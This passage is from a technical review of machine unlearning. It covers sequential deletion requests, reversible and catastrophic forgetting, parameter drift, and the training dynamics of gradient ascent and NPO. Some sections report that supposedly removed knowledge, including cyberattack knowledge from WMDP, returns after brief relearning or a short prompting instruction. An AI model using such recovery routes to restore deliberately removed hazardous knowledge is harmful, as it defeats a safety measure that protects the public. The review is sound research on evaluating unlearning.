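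The full-weight chain kept its utility partly by forgetting less. Its forget score fell from 0.839 after the first request to 0.604 after the fourth, while plain SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.000. Muizz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed five classes one after another from a 20-class classifier. UnAct kept the removed classes forgotten, but its accuracy on the remaining classes began to fall after the third request and was 70.1% after the fifth. SSD's accuracy on the remaining classes was still 85.7% after the fifth request, but by then it recognised the removed classes more than half the time. Stable utility can therefore mean that the method has stopped removing anything.

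### From 6 to 100 requests

Xu and colleagues followed chains of up to 100 requests and tested whether relearning could undo the damage. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance falls far on both the forget set and the retain set. They call it reversible if relearning brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level. Together these give four regimes:

- Reversible and non-catastrophic: the model gets worse mainly on the forget set, and relearning restores it. Single requests usually ended here.
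- Reversible and catastrophic: performance collapses on everything, but relearning restores it.
- Irreversible and catastrophic: performance collapses on everything and relearning fails.
- Irreversible and non-catastrophic: the model permanently loses the forget set and nothing else, which is the goal of unlearning.

The definitions contain no numerical cut-offs, and Xu and colleagues say that precise ones are hard to set because they depend on the method and the task.

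The experiments tested unlearning in two language models, using scientific abstracts and computer code for Yi-6B and mathematics problems for Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the results for gradient ascent without a retain term. The scores are accuracy on the retain set for Yi-6B and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, for Qwen-2.5-7B. Relearning used all the data that the chain had removed.

| Model | Learning rate (millionths) | Requests | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning |
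|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 3 | 100 | 65.5 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Yi-6B | 5 | 100 | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Yi-6B | 30 | 6 | 65.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| Yi-6B | 30 | 100 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 6 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5 | 6 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5 | 100 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30 | 6 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

For Yi-6B at the highest learning rate, collapse becomes irreversible somewhere between 6 and 100 requests. The same is true for Qwen-2.5-7B at a learning rate of 5 millionths, but at 30 millionths its collapse is already irreversible by the sixth request. Xu and colleagues also tested 50 requests, but for that length they published only plots of the models' internals. The score before relearning does not help narrow the interval, because for Qwen-2.5-7B it was always zero, whether or not the ability later came back.

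The range between 6 and 100 requests is wide enough to contain either a jump or a steady decline. Six requests lowered Yi-6B's recovered accuracy by 6.8 points, or about 1.1 points per request. At that rate, accuracy would reach zero after about 58 requests, so a steady decline would also produce total loss by 100. The loss on retained text is slightly more informative. After relearning, it was 0.38 above its original value for the 6-request chain and 11.5 above it for the 100-request chain, where a straight line predicts 6.3. The damage therefore grew faster than the number of requests. After the 100-request chain, the recovered model predicted text worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary would.

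Qwen-2.5-7B's decline is further from linear. Six requests at 5 millionths lowered its score by 2.3 points after relearning, which extrapolates to a score of about 42 after 100 requests, but the actual score was zero. GSM8K counts only correct final answers, so a moderate rise in errors per reasoning step could produce much of this drop. Xu and colleagues gave no perplexities for this model that would show whether it did.

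With NPO, the damage instead slowed as requests accumulated. At the highest learning rate, Yi-6B's recovered accuracy was 59.4% after 6 requests and 45.6% after 100, where a linear extrapolation would give zero. That last score is also hard to place in either regime, since the model had permanently lost a good deal of accuracy without collapsing completely.

Xu and colleagues repeated the 100-request chains for gradient ascent with four seeds and a different order of requests each time. Recovered accuracy was 65.0% at a learning rate of 5 millionths and 1.8% at 30 millionths, and each varied by less than a percentage point. The results at both rates are therefore reliable, but both rates are far from the boundary.

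### What counts as irreversible

Whether a collapse is reversible also depends on how hard the experimenters try to reverse it. Xu and colleagues took a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to zero after 100 requests, and retrained it on different kinds and amounts of data:

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
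| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

This collapse would have looked irreversible if tested with only a small amount of unrelated text, but relearning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy with a tenth of the data. The one apparent case of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting also rests on a limited relearning test. Xu and colleagues found it with a method that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests and relearning on half as much retained data, accuracy was 46.9% on the forget set, down from 78.9% originally, and 58.3% on the retain set, down from 65.5%. They call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible because they restricted the relearning data. In their main experiments, even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

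To explain the regimes, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as a change Eᵢ to the weights of each layer i. The resulting change in the network's output is a sum of terms, some containing a single Eᵢ and others a product of two or more. When the changes are small, the terms with a single Eᵢ dominate and most of the network's internal structure survives. As the changes grow and spread over many layers, the products dominate and the damage becomes harder to undo. This can explain why damage grows faster than the number of requests. But this sum changes smoothly, so the argument gives no reason to expect a critical value.

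It also suggests that the size of the change matters more than the number of requests. The results for Yi-6B partly support this. Relearning reversed the damage from one hundred requests at a learning rate of 5 millionths more completely than the damage from six requests at 30 millionths, even though the total learning rate was nearly three times as high for the hundred requests. So neither the number of requests nor the total learning rate ranks the outcomes correctly.

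### Removing concepts one at a time or together

Lee and colleagues compared the number of removals with the distance the weights had moved. They started with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, with over 98% accuracy according to an image classifier. They removed 12 styles in one experiment and 12 objects in another. After each removal, they tested the model on 12 other styles and 8 objects that it was supposed to keep.

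Sequential removal ruined the model, while joint removal, which restarted from the original weights at every request, did far less harm. To find out why, the study measured parameter drift, ‖θₙ − θ₀‖, where θ₀ is the original weights and θₙ is the weights after n requests.

Drift was similar in both versions after the first request. As the number of forgotten concepts rose to 12, drift grew much larger in the sequential version but stayed almost constant in the joint one. Removing each concept separately from the original model also produced about the same small drift. The number of concepts therefore predicts the damage poorly, while drift fits the results of both versions.

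By the sixth concept, sequential removal had moved the model substantially further from its original weights than joint removal had, although both had taken 2,100 steps. To check whether extra training explained the difference, Lee and colleagues had stopped each procedure as soon as 99% of its test images no longer showed the unwanted concepts. The sequential updates apparently kept moving the model away from its original weights, while the joint updates partly cancelled out or settled around a nearby solution. They leave the reason open.

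They also tried to reduce the drift directly by penalising large updates, restricting training to the weights most relevant to the concept, or removing each concept separately and merging the resulting models. All three lowered drift and preserved more of the model's other abilities, and merging worked best overall. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that the damage falls when an experimenter lowers the drift.

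The theory behind this is a bound on how much the loss on retained concepts can change:

|L(θₙ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ₀)‖ · ‖θₙ − θ₀‖ + ½‖H(θ₀)‖ · ‖θₙ − θ₀‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient of that loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature. If both are small at the original weights, a small drift can do little harm. The formula comes from an approximation that holds near those weights. When Lee and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, the curvature was tiny for small moves and larger for big ones. The loss may therefore rise slowly at first and steeply later, without any critical distance. The classifier can make such a rise look more abrupt, because it records only whether it recognises the concept in each picture.

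Distance does not fully explain the damage either, because two models that have drifted equally far can differ in what they have lost. Styles that resembled a removed style were damaged more than unrelated objects, even with the limits on drift. Lee and colleagues reduced this damage by removing the part of each update that affected similar concepts.

The experiment measured the model after every request, but it used one random order of styles and one of objects, so a sudden loss at a particular request could come from the concept removed at that point. The collapse also came after different numbers of requests in different settings. Concept Ablation, the main method tested, failed after a few requests. A newer method performed much better at the start but still collapsed by the twelfth request, and six removals were enough to cause collapse when the concepts were celebrities. These differences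 are evidence against a universal critical number of requests, but not against a critical amount of drift for a given model. Lee and colleagues found that a single concept can vanish abruptly as the weights move in a straight line from their original to their unlearned values, but that is an effect of the strength of one update rather than the number of requests.

### More sampled answers

A method can also have a minimum that doesn't depend on how much it must forget. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) proposed Partial Model Collapse, which trains a model on its own answers. "Collapse" here means that the model's answers lose their variety, though the model may remain useful.

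For each question in the forget set, the model generates n answers. A selection rule favours answers that share the fewest words with the model's original answer, and the model then trains on the selected one. The procedure repeats with new samples, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. The method logically requires at least two sampled answers per question, because the selection rule has no effect when n = 1.

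A simplified calculation shows how larger values of n speed up forgetting. Suppose the model gives its original answer with probability q, the rule always selects a different answer if there is one, and training copies the selected answers perfectly. The original answer is then selected only if all n samples match it, so its probability falls from q to qⁿ in each round. Starting from 0.99 with n = 5, it falls to 0.951, 0.778, 0.285 and 0.002 in four rounds. With n = 2, a similar fall takes between nine and ten rounds. In both cases, the probability stays high for a while and then drops quickly, although the formula contains no threshold.

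In practice the samples must also include an alternative. If q is 0.99, five samples include an alternative only about 5% of the time, and it takes 69 samples to have a 50% chance of getting one. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if a model always gave the same answer, but they did not encounter this in language models.

Unlearning in the small language model Phi-1.5 got stronger as n increased. Utility stayed stable for the first six passes through the data, though it varied more between runs when n was large. The forget set was the same 10% of TOFU throughout, so these results don't show whether there is a critical forget-set size.

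Scholten and colleagues also saw utility drop considerably when the answers lost their variety, then recover quickly as training continued. An experimenter who stopped training at the drop would have recorded a collapse. Where possible, experiments that vary the amount forgotten should therefore continue training for a while after any sudden drop.

### Larger models and the five tests

Testing whether a collapse sharpens with model size requires varying the amount forgotten at each size. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports smooth trends with size instead. Before unlearning, memorisation grew as a power law in the number of weights, with verbatim recall close to its maximum at 7 billion. Both the paper's own method and SimNPO nevertheless brought models of all sizes to similar forget scores.

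*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* tested forget sets of up to 20% on models of two sizes. The larger model's curves were flatter, whereas a phase transition at a fixed critical value would have made them steeper. This could mean that there is no phase transition, or that the critical value is above 20% for the larger model, and two model sizes are too few to tell which. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the critical value might rise with model size. After 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights still had 40.5% accuracy on the retain set, while one with 8 billion had 0.2%. The learning rates also differed slightly (5 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶), so model size may not be the only cause.

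The studies vary widely in how well they meet the requirements for a continuous measure, dense sampling and repeated runs:

| Study | Amounts measured | Repeats | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZeroUnlearn* | 7, from 10 to 1,000 facts | Averages with spreads | Perplexity, recall scores |
| *RapidUn* | 4, from 10 to 80 examples | 3 seeds | Perplexity, trigger success |
| Muizz and colleagues | From 1 image to a whole class | 1 seed, 5 classes | Accuracy |
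| Tang and Khanna | 4, from 1 to 4 requests | 1 run | Word overlap |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 and 100 requests | 4 seeds at 100 requests | Accuracy, perplexity, activations |
| Lee and colleagues | 12, from 1 to 12 concepts | 1 order of styles, 1 of objects | Accuracy, drift |

The two sweeps without a collapse, ZeroUnlearn and RapidUn, are also the only two that use perplexity and repeat their measurements at every amount. Better measurement may have revealed a smooth curve where a cruder test would have suggested a jump. But both sweeps enlarged a single request instead of making a series of requests, and the comparison of sequential with joint removal gives good reason to think a series is more dangerous. Measuring a series at every request, with ten or more seeds and a continuous score, would distinguish between the two explanations.

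The remaining test is to reverse the direction of change and look for hysteresis, and relearning comes closest to this. When a model has unlearned by gradient ascent, relearning on the forget set takes steps of the opposite sign on the same data. In the Yi-6B experiment, relearning on a tenth of that data raised accuracy from zero to 67.3%. Comparing this recovery with the earlier decline would require measuring accuracy after each of the 100 removals.

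## How unlearning behaves as the update gets stronger

An experimenter can vary the strength of an update without training the model again. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θᵤ for the weights after unlearning, the formula

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

describes the straight line between them. At t = 0 the model is the original, at t = 0.5 it has half of every weight change, and at t = 1 it is the unlearned model. The forget set, the number of requests and the amount of training are the same at every point, so only the strength varies. Each point needs an evaluation but no training, which makes dense sampling cheap.

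### Sudden forgetting along a straight line

Lee and colleagues followed this line in their image generator. For many concepts, a classifier recognised the concept in nearly 100% of the generated pictures over most of the line, and then that share fell sharply to 0%. The value of t at which it fell varied by concept.

These thresholds complicate model merging, because averaging several unlearned models may apply only part of each concept's update. If that part is too weak to reach the concept's threshold, the merged model can still draw the concept almost as well as before.

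The value of t at which a concept disappears also depends on where training stopped. If longer training had moved the weights twice as far in the same direction, the concept would have disappeared at half that value. To compare concepts, an experimenter therefore needs the distance at which each one disappears, t‖θᵤ − θ₀‖.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) applies the same test to language models, with 16 equally spaced points on each path. The models behaved much like the original along a large part of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain regions. On the MUSE benchmark, the models got worse at continuing forgotten passages word for word before they got worse at answering questions about the content. On TOFU, the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones fell earlier and more smoothly than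 "forget quality" rose. Forget quality measures how closely a model's output probabilities resemble those of a retrained model. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses the wording and only later removes the knowledge.

### Whether the scores create the jump

A yes-or-no classifier can make a steady change in the pictures look abrupt. Suppose it computes a margin for each picture and reports the concept as present when the margin is positive. If the average margin falls steadily from +10 at t = 0 to −10 at t = 1, with a standard deviation of 1 between pictures, accuracy is still 97.7% at t = 0.4 but only 2.3% at t = 0.6.

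This may not be the whole explanation, because the sample pictures that Lee and colleagues published look unchanged until the threshold and then lose the concept abruptly. One possible reason is that the generator builds a picture in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so a slight difference early on could lead to a different picture. The abrupt loss could also come from the unlearning method, which trains the model to draw a harmless substitute, called an anchor, in place of the unwanted concept. Lee and colleagues found that the weight changes depended mainly on the anchor and were very similar for different concepts that shared one. If each picture has to show either the concept or the anchor, a gradual change in the weights could produce a real switch in the pictures. Plotting the classifier's margin and the model's training loss along the line would help to distinguish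 these explanations.

Forget quality on TOFU has a similar problem, because it is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, D, between the cumulative distributions from the unlearned and retrained models. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two underlying distributions were the same. With 400 measurements from each model, it is roughly 2e^(−400D²) unless D is very small. As D shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the p-value rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, 0.04 and 0.70. On a linear axis, forget quality therefore appears to stay at zero while D shrinks, then rise sharply.

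The p-value cannot explain why verbatim recall fades before question answering on MUSE, because both scores there measure word overlap. Text length might explain it, because at the same error rate per token, a long output is more likely to contain an error than a short one. Word overlap penalizes a single wrong word less than exact match does, but that word can still make the rest of a long continuation diverge from the original. Verbatim recall could therefore fade first even if only one underlying quantity were declining. Testing with passages and answers of equal length would show whether unlearning has two stages.

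The straight line cannot show hysteresis, because each model on it depends only on t and not on the direction of travel. It could show whether the drop steepens with model size, but Cheng and Amiri compared sizes along other paths, between two separately unlearned models. They measured how far the forget scores rose above the worse endpoint along the way. With a forget set of 1%, the largest rise was 18.1 for a model with 1 billion weights, 9.6 for 3 billion and 7.5 for 8 billion. The larger models thus had smoother paths, but they had also unlearned less well, and a path between two models that have forgotten little is likely to be smoother anyway.

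### Gradient ascent and NPO

The straight line shows what a finished update does at different strengths. Training itself follows a path that depends on the loss, and the losses of gradient ascent and NPO produce very different paths. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to a forget-set answer y after the prompt x, and E for the average over the forget set. Gradient ascent amounts to minimising

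L_GA = E[log π_θ(y|x)], with gradient ∇L_GA = E[∇log π_θ(y|x)].

As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so L_GA has no lower limit.

For NPO, let r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π_ref is the frozen original model. The loss and gradient are

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)], with gradient ∇L_NPO = E[W ∇log π_θ(y|x)], where W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by W, which measures how much the model still favours the text. At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same step. Afterwards W shrinks, at a rate that depends on β:

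| W | r when β = 1 | r when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ |

For a 100-token answer, a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ means that each token's probability has fallen by only about a fifth.

Zhang and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to show why gradient ascent makes the weights diverge. Once the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, the gradient for that label is approximately the input itself. This gradient does not shrink as forgetting proceeds, so each further step moves the weights by about the same amount, and the weights diverge in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly.

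A simplified calculation shows the size of the difference. Let s be the amount by which the log-probability of the forgotten text has fallen, and suppose each step of gradient ascent increases s by 1. With β = 1, NPO increases s by about 2/(1 + e^s) per step, which adds up as follows:

| Steps | s under gradient ascent | s under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 |

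NPO never stops completely, but each further unit of s takes nearly three times as many steps as the last. This gives an experimenter far more time to stop training before the damage becomes severe.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent on 5% of the TOFU authors quickly drove utility to zero. Forget quality improved very briefly, then fell too. This rise and fall is what one would expect if training carried the model past the retrained model. The two are similar at some point, but nothing in L_GA keeps the weights there.

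### A long wait before the fall

Gradient ascent can also be slow to start. If a model chooses between two answers and has learned to give the correct one with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the model's internal score for that answer is 1 − p. When p is 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of its maximum, and it grows as the model forgets.

Suppose training pushes p from 0.999 down to 0.1 in this way. About 90% of the steps lower p from 0.999 to 0.99, another 9% lower it to 0.9, and only about 1% take it the rest of the way to 0.1. A graph of accuracy against steps would show a long plateau followed by a collapse, although the same smooth equation applies throughout. NPO has the same plateau, since W stays close to 1 until the probability has fallen noticeably.

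This could explain the experiment with planted strings, in which recall vanished somewhere between update lengths of 100 and 400. Real training differs from the calculation in several ways. For example, the widely used Adam optimiser rescales small gradients, which would shorten the wait.

Because of the plateau, accuracy is also a poor early sign of the coming drop. The loss on the forget set is a better one. As p falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the loss rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.010, while the model still answers almost everything correctly.

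### When a small deviation grows

Linear stability analysis determines whether training returns a slightly disturbed model to its original weights or carries it further away. Adding a forget loss, which training tries to raise, extends the single-weight example of a numerical blow-up to unlearning. Let w be the distance from the original weight. Let the retain loss be ½h_r w² and the forget loss ½h_f w², where h_r and h_f are the curvatures. Both losses are lowest at w = 0 because the original training fitted both the retain and forget sets.

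Each unlearning step goes down the retain loss with weight 1 − α and up the forget loss with weight α. The gradients are h_r w and h_f w, so the step is

w ← (1 − ηh)w, where h = (1 − α)h_r − αh_f.

After k steps the deviation is (1 − ηh)^k times its starting value, so it shrinks if |1 − ηh| is below 1 and grows if |1 − ηh| is above 1. It grows in two cases. If h is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot, as in a numerical blow-up. If h is negative, the forget term outweighs the retain term and pushes the weight steadily away.

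With equal curvatures of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the critical value of α is exactly 0.5:

| α | Factor per step | Deviation after 100 steps | Deviation after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.49 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 1.002 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.02 | 7.2 | 20,000 |

The change around 0.5 is gradual after 100 steps and much steeper after 500. It would be perfectly sharp only after infinitely many steps. This resembles finite-size scaling, except that the length of training grows instead of the system, which remains a single weight.

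A real network's loss has a separate curvature along each of many directions in weight space, and the weights leave their original position if the deviation grows along any of them. In ordinary training, as the learning rate increases, the deviation first starts to grow along the direction with the largest curvature, λ₁. This gives the standard condition that the learning rate must stay below 2/λ₁.

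### Random batches and coherence

Training normally estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the factor in the single-weight model varies from step to step. This randomness alone can make the process unstable, in the sense that the average squared deviation grows. Suppose the factor is 0.4 or 1.4 with equal probability. Its average is 0.9, so the average deviation shrinks, but the average of its square is 1.06, so the average squared deviation grows by 6% per step.

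In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) calculated when this happens during unlearning. Their condition depends on coherence, which measures how much different examples pull the weights in the same directions. Near the original weights, an example's gradient is its curvature matrix times the deviation from those weights, so examples with similar curvature matrices have similar gradients. Chang and Khanna pair each retain example with each forget example, take a weighted average of the two curvature matrices, and calculate the coherence σ across all the pairs. For N pairs with equal curvature, σ is N if they all curve along the same direction and 1 if each curves along a direction of its own.

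High coherence keeps the model where it is. When retain and forget examples pull along the same directions, descent on one set cancels much of the ascent on the other. Low coherence means less cancellation and more variation between batches. Chang and Khanna prove that the average squared deviation grows without limit if

λ_max(D) ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r √(n_f/B − 1)]).

Here D is the average of the combined curvature matrices, λ_max(D) is its largest curvature in any direction, n_r and n_f are the numbers of retain and forget examples, and B is the batch size. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes the condition easier to meet. If every batch contains all the data, both square roots are zero and the condition cannot hold, because it covers only instability from randomness.

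A second theorem gives a level of λ_max(D) below which unlearning can converge. It proves only that unlearning converges there for some set of curvature matrices, so it does not guarantee that a particular model is stable.

Chang and Khanna first tested the boundary on artificial curvature matrices, with 50 retain and 50 forget examples, α = 0.1 and λ_max(D) = 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, the formula predicts divergence for σ below about 35 with batches of 25, and below about 71 with batches of 10. They ran 1,000 updates at each setting and counted a run as divergent if the weights had grown at least 1,000-fold. The observed boundary followed the predicted one closely, especially for batches of 10 or more. A few extreme runs can dominate an average squared deviation, as in the example with factors of 0.4 and 1.4, where a typical run shrinks. But rare runs could not have produced this match,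 because the experiment recorded the majority outcome of ten runs at each setting.

The theory also predicts that memorised examples are easier to dislodge. A model that fits random noise in each example learns something different from each one, which lowers coherence. In a two-layer network trained on 50 examples, the settings with low training loss but high test error, a sign of memorisation, were also the ones where the forget loss rose most during unlearning. Chang and Khanna then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 pictures with different amounts of added noise. They unlearned 10% of the training set and recorded the average forget loss:

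| Step | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 400 | 1.44 | 2.39 | 5.51 |

The noisiest pictures were forgotten fastest, as predicted. The two lower noise levels are hard to tell apart, since the standard deviations at step 400 were 1.56 and 1.28. The experiment also used noise as a stand-in for coherence, which is difficult to compute for a large network. At the lowest noise level, the loss rose about 20-fold between steps 200 and 400. This growth is roughly exponential, though it looks sudden on a linear axis.

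### Divergence as success and as failure

Chang and Khanna say a model has resisted unlearning if it returns to its original weights, and has successfully forgotten if it diverges from them. Zhang and colleagues attribute collapse to the divergence of gradient ascent. Both descriptions can be true of the same run, because we can't infer where a model ends up from the fact that it escaped its original weights. The ResNet-18 results include the loss on the forget set but not on the retain set, so they don't show whether the model was still useful. The linear theory can't resolve this either, because it applies only close to the original weights.

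The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which data are easy to forget. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, scored unlearned image classifiers by how closely their accuracy on forget, retain and test images matched a retrained model's. With ordinary training and a combination of ascent and descent, the score on CIFAR-100 was 78.3 for highly memorised images and 83.7 for images with little memorisation, and on ImageNet it was 78.8 and 88.5. Memorised images were harder to unlearn by this measure, although Chang and Khanna found them easier to dislodge. A retrained model would often get memorised images wrong, so matching it requires a large change on those images and little change elsewhere.

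For a random forget set, a good result requires almost no loss of accuracy. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, point out that a retrained model has seen neither the forgotten examples nor the test examples, and both come from the same source, so its accuracy on the two should be nearly equal. They prove that the two accuracies differ by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 500 forgotten examples, the probability of a difference of 10 percentage points or more is below 0.01%.

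Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 with many settings, both alone and alternating with descent on the retain set. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model close to its original state or severely damaged it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs of gradient ascent came close to the retrained models, but finding those runs would require knowing the right learning rate and stopping time in advance. For another forget set, containing 0.2% of the data, some alternating runs worked but took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

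Exponential growth can produce this pattern, which looks like two separate regimes, without any threshold in training length. Suppose that forgetting requires a deviation of 1 and severe damage begins at 3. A deviation that starts at 0.001 and grows by 2% per step reaches 1 after 349 steps and 3 only 55 steps later. An experimenter who tried 150, 300 and 600 steps would find two models that had not forgotten and one that was severely damaged.

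Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a similarly narrow middle ground across six methods and three language models. They selected settings that forgot well while preserving utility, then added a short instruction to each question the model then failed, telling it to focus on certain words in the question. On average, this recovered about half of the forgotten answers about BBC news and nearly a third of those about the Harry Potter books. So some runs that seem to land in the middle ground still leave much of the knowledge in place. The researchers did not increase the update strength in small steps, so their results cannot show how abruptly one outcome gives way to the other.

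### How much weight the retain set needs

The balance between the forget and retain terms is a more direct place to look for a critical strength. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues solved a version of logistic regression, a simple classifier, in which the best weights have an exact formula. In the simplest case there is one weight w, and every example, forgotten or retained, has the same loss e^(−w). A penalty of (λ/2)w² keeps the weight finite. Correct unlearning would match retraining without the forget set, which leaves w unchanged because the remaining examples carry the same information. But subtracting the average forget loss from the average retain loss cancels the two completely. Only the penalty remains, and it drives w to zero, leaving the classifier with no ability to classify.

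Multiplying the forget loss by an adjustable strength c extends this example. Setting the gradient to zero gives we^w = (1 − c)/λ, and for λ = 0.01 the weight settles as follows:

| Forget strength c | Weight w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.0036 | −0.81 |
| 1.0037 | No resting point |

The minimum value of we^w is −1/e, at w = −1. Once c exceeds 1 + λ/e, or about 1.0037, the equation has no solution and training drives the weight towards minus infinity. Smaller training steps would not remove this critical strength, though they would prevent a blow-up caused by too high a learning rate. The classifier is already useless at c = 1, where w changes sign, so a pass-or-fail accuracy score would show the threshold there, while a plot of the weight would show it at about 1.0037.

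Tang and Khanna derived a minimum retain weight for a two-layer network trained on examples that mix a shared signal with random noise. If ρ is the weight on the average retain loss and 1 − ρ the weight on the average forget loss, their guarantee requires

ρ ≥ |R|/(|R| + |F|),

where |R| and |F| are the sizes of the two sets. When the forget set is 5% of the data, ρ must be at least 0.95. The reason lies in how training uses the data. Each batch contains equal numbers of retain and forget examples, so by the time training has gone through the retain set once, it has used every forget example 19 times. Giving the retain term 19 times the weight compensates exactly for this repetition.

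The theorem guarantees that training preserves what the model has learned from the retain set if ρ is above a certain limit and the shared signal is strong enough. The model does not necessarily collapse as soon as ρ drops below that limit. The limit also depends on the training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers the model towards flatter regions of the loss. Tang and Khanna prove that SAM learns the retained signal faster and can therefore use a smaller retain weight. In their experiments, SAM generally preserved more accuracy on retained and test images, but ordinary training often made the model forget more of the data it was meant to forget.

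A strong retain term can also cause a sudden change in the opposite direction. Sondej and Yang (2025) saw this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* when they used Circuit Breakers to remove knowledge about cyberattacks from Llama-3.1-8B. This method pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell for a while, then the retain term abruptly undid much of the forgetting within the same run.

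### When slight damage makes forgetting reversible

Sondej and Yang also looked for the point at which forgetting stops being durable. They ran unlearning 50 times on the same model and the cyberattack questions from the WMDP benchmark, and split each run in two at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. For relearning, they used related facts that were not in the test.

Relearning usually reversed the forgetting from the second phase, but accuracy never recovered beyond its level when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. For a model with a retain loss of 2.5, that rise increases perplexity by only a quarter of a percent. Most benchmarks would not register such a change, so a model can pass a utility test after its unlearning has become easy to reverse.

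Sondej and Yang attribute this to damage to general knowledge. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, they calculated the update that would make it forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same update weakened the model's recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, presumably because both answers rely on the same general knowledge about capitals. An unlearning method can lower its forget score by damaging that shared knowledge. Later training on other capitals repairs the damage, and the forgotten answer returns.

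CIR, the paper's own method, tries to prevent this by removing the most common patterns from the activations and gradients before it calculates each update, so what remains is more specific to the fact in question. When CIR was allowed to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by 1% instead of 0.1%, accuracy after relearning improved very little. The extra updates had continued to lower the probability of generating the harmful answers during unlearning, but this effect did not last.

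The 0.1% limit is less firmly established than the general pattern. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest limit at which the pattern still held in these 50 runs, which all used variants of CIR on one model and one dataset. This does not show that durability changes abruptly at 0.1%, because the updates could become gradually less specific as training continues. To test whether the forgetting becomes reversible all at once, researchers could save many versions of a single run on both sides of the limit and try relearning from each.

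## Critical dataset size: networks that lose a general rule when data are removed

The unlearning methods described so far push a model away from the data it should forget. A network can also lose an ability when ordinary training continues without some of its data. The best evidence comes from modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic on which Bi and colleagues studied grokking. Modulo the prime 113, there are 113², or 12,769, possible sums, and experimenters divide them between training and testing.

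*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this late switch from memorised answers to a general rule, and found that networks needed more training to make the switch when the dataset was smaller. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), one small transformer got every training sum right by step 200, but its loss on new sums began to fall only around step 3,500. It generalised well by step 6,000.

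### Two ways to fit the same data

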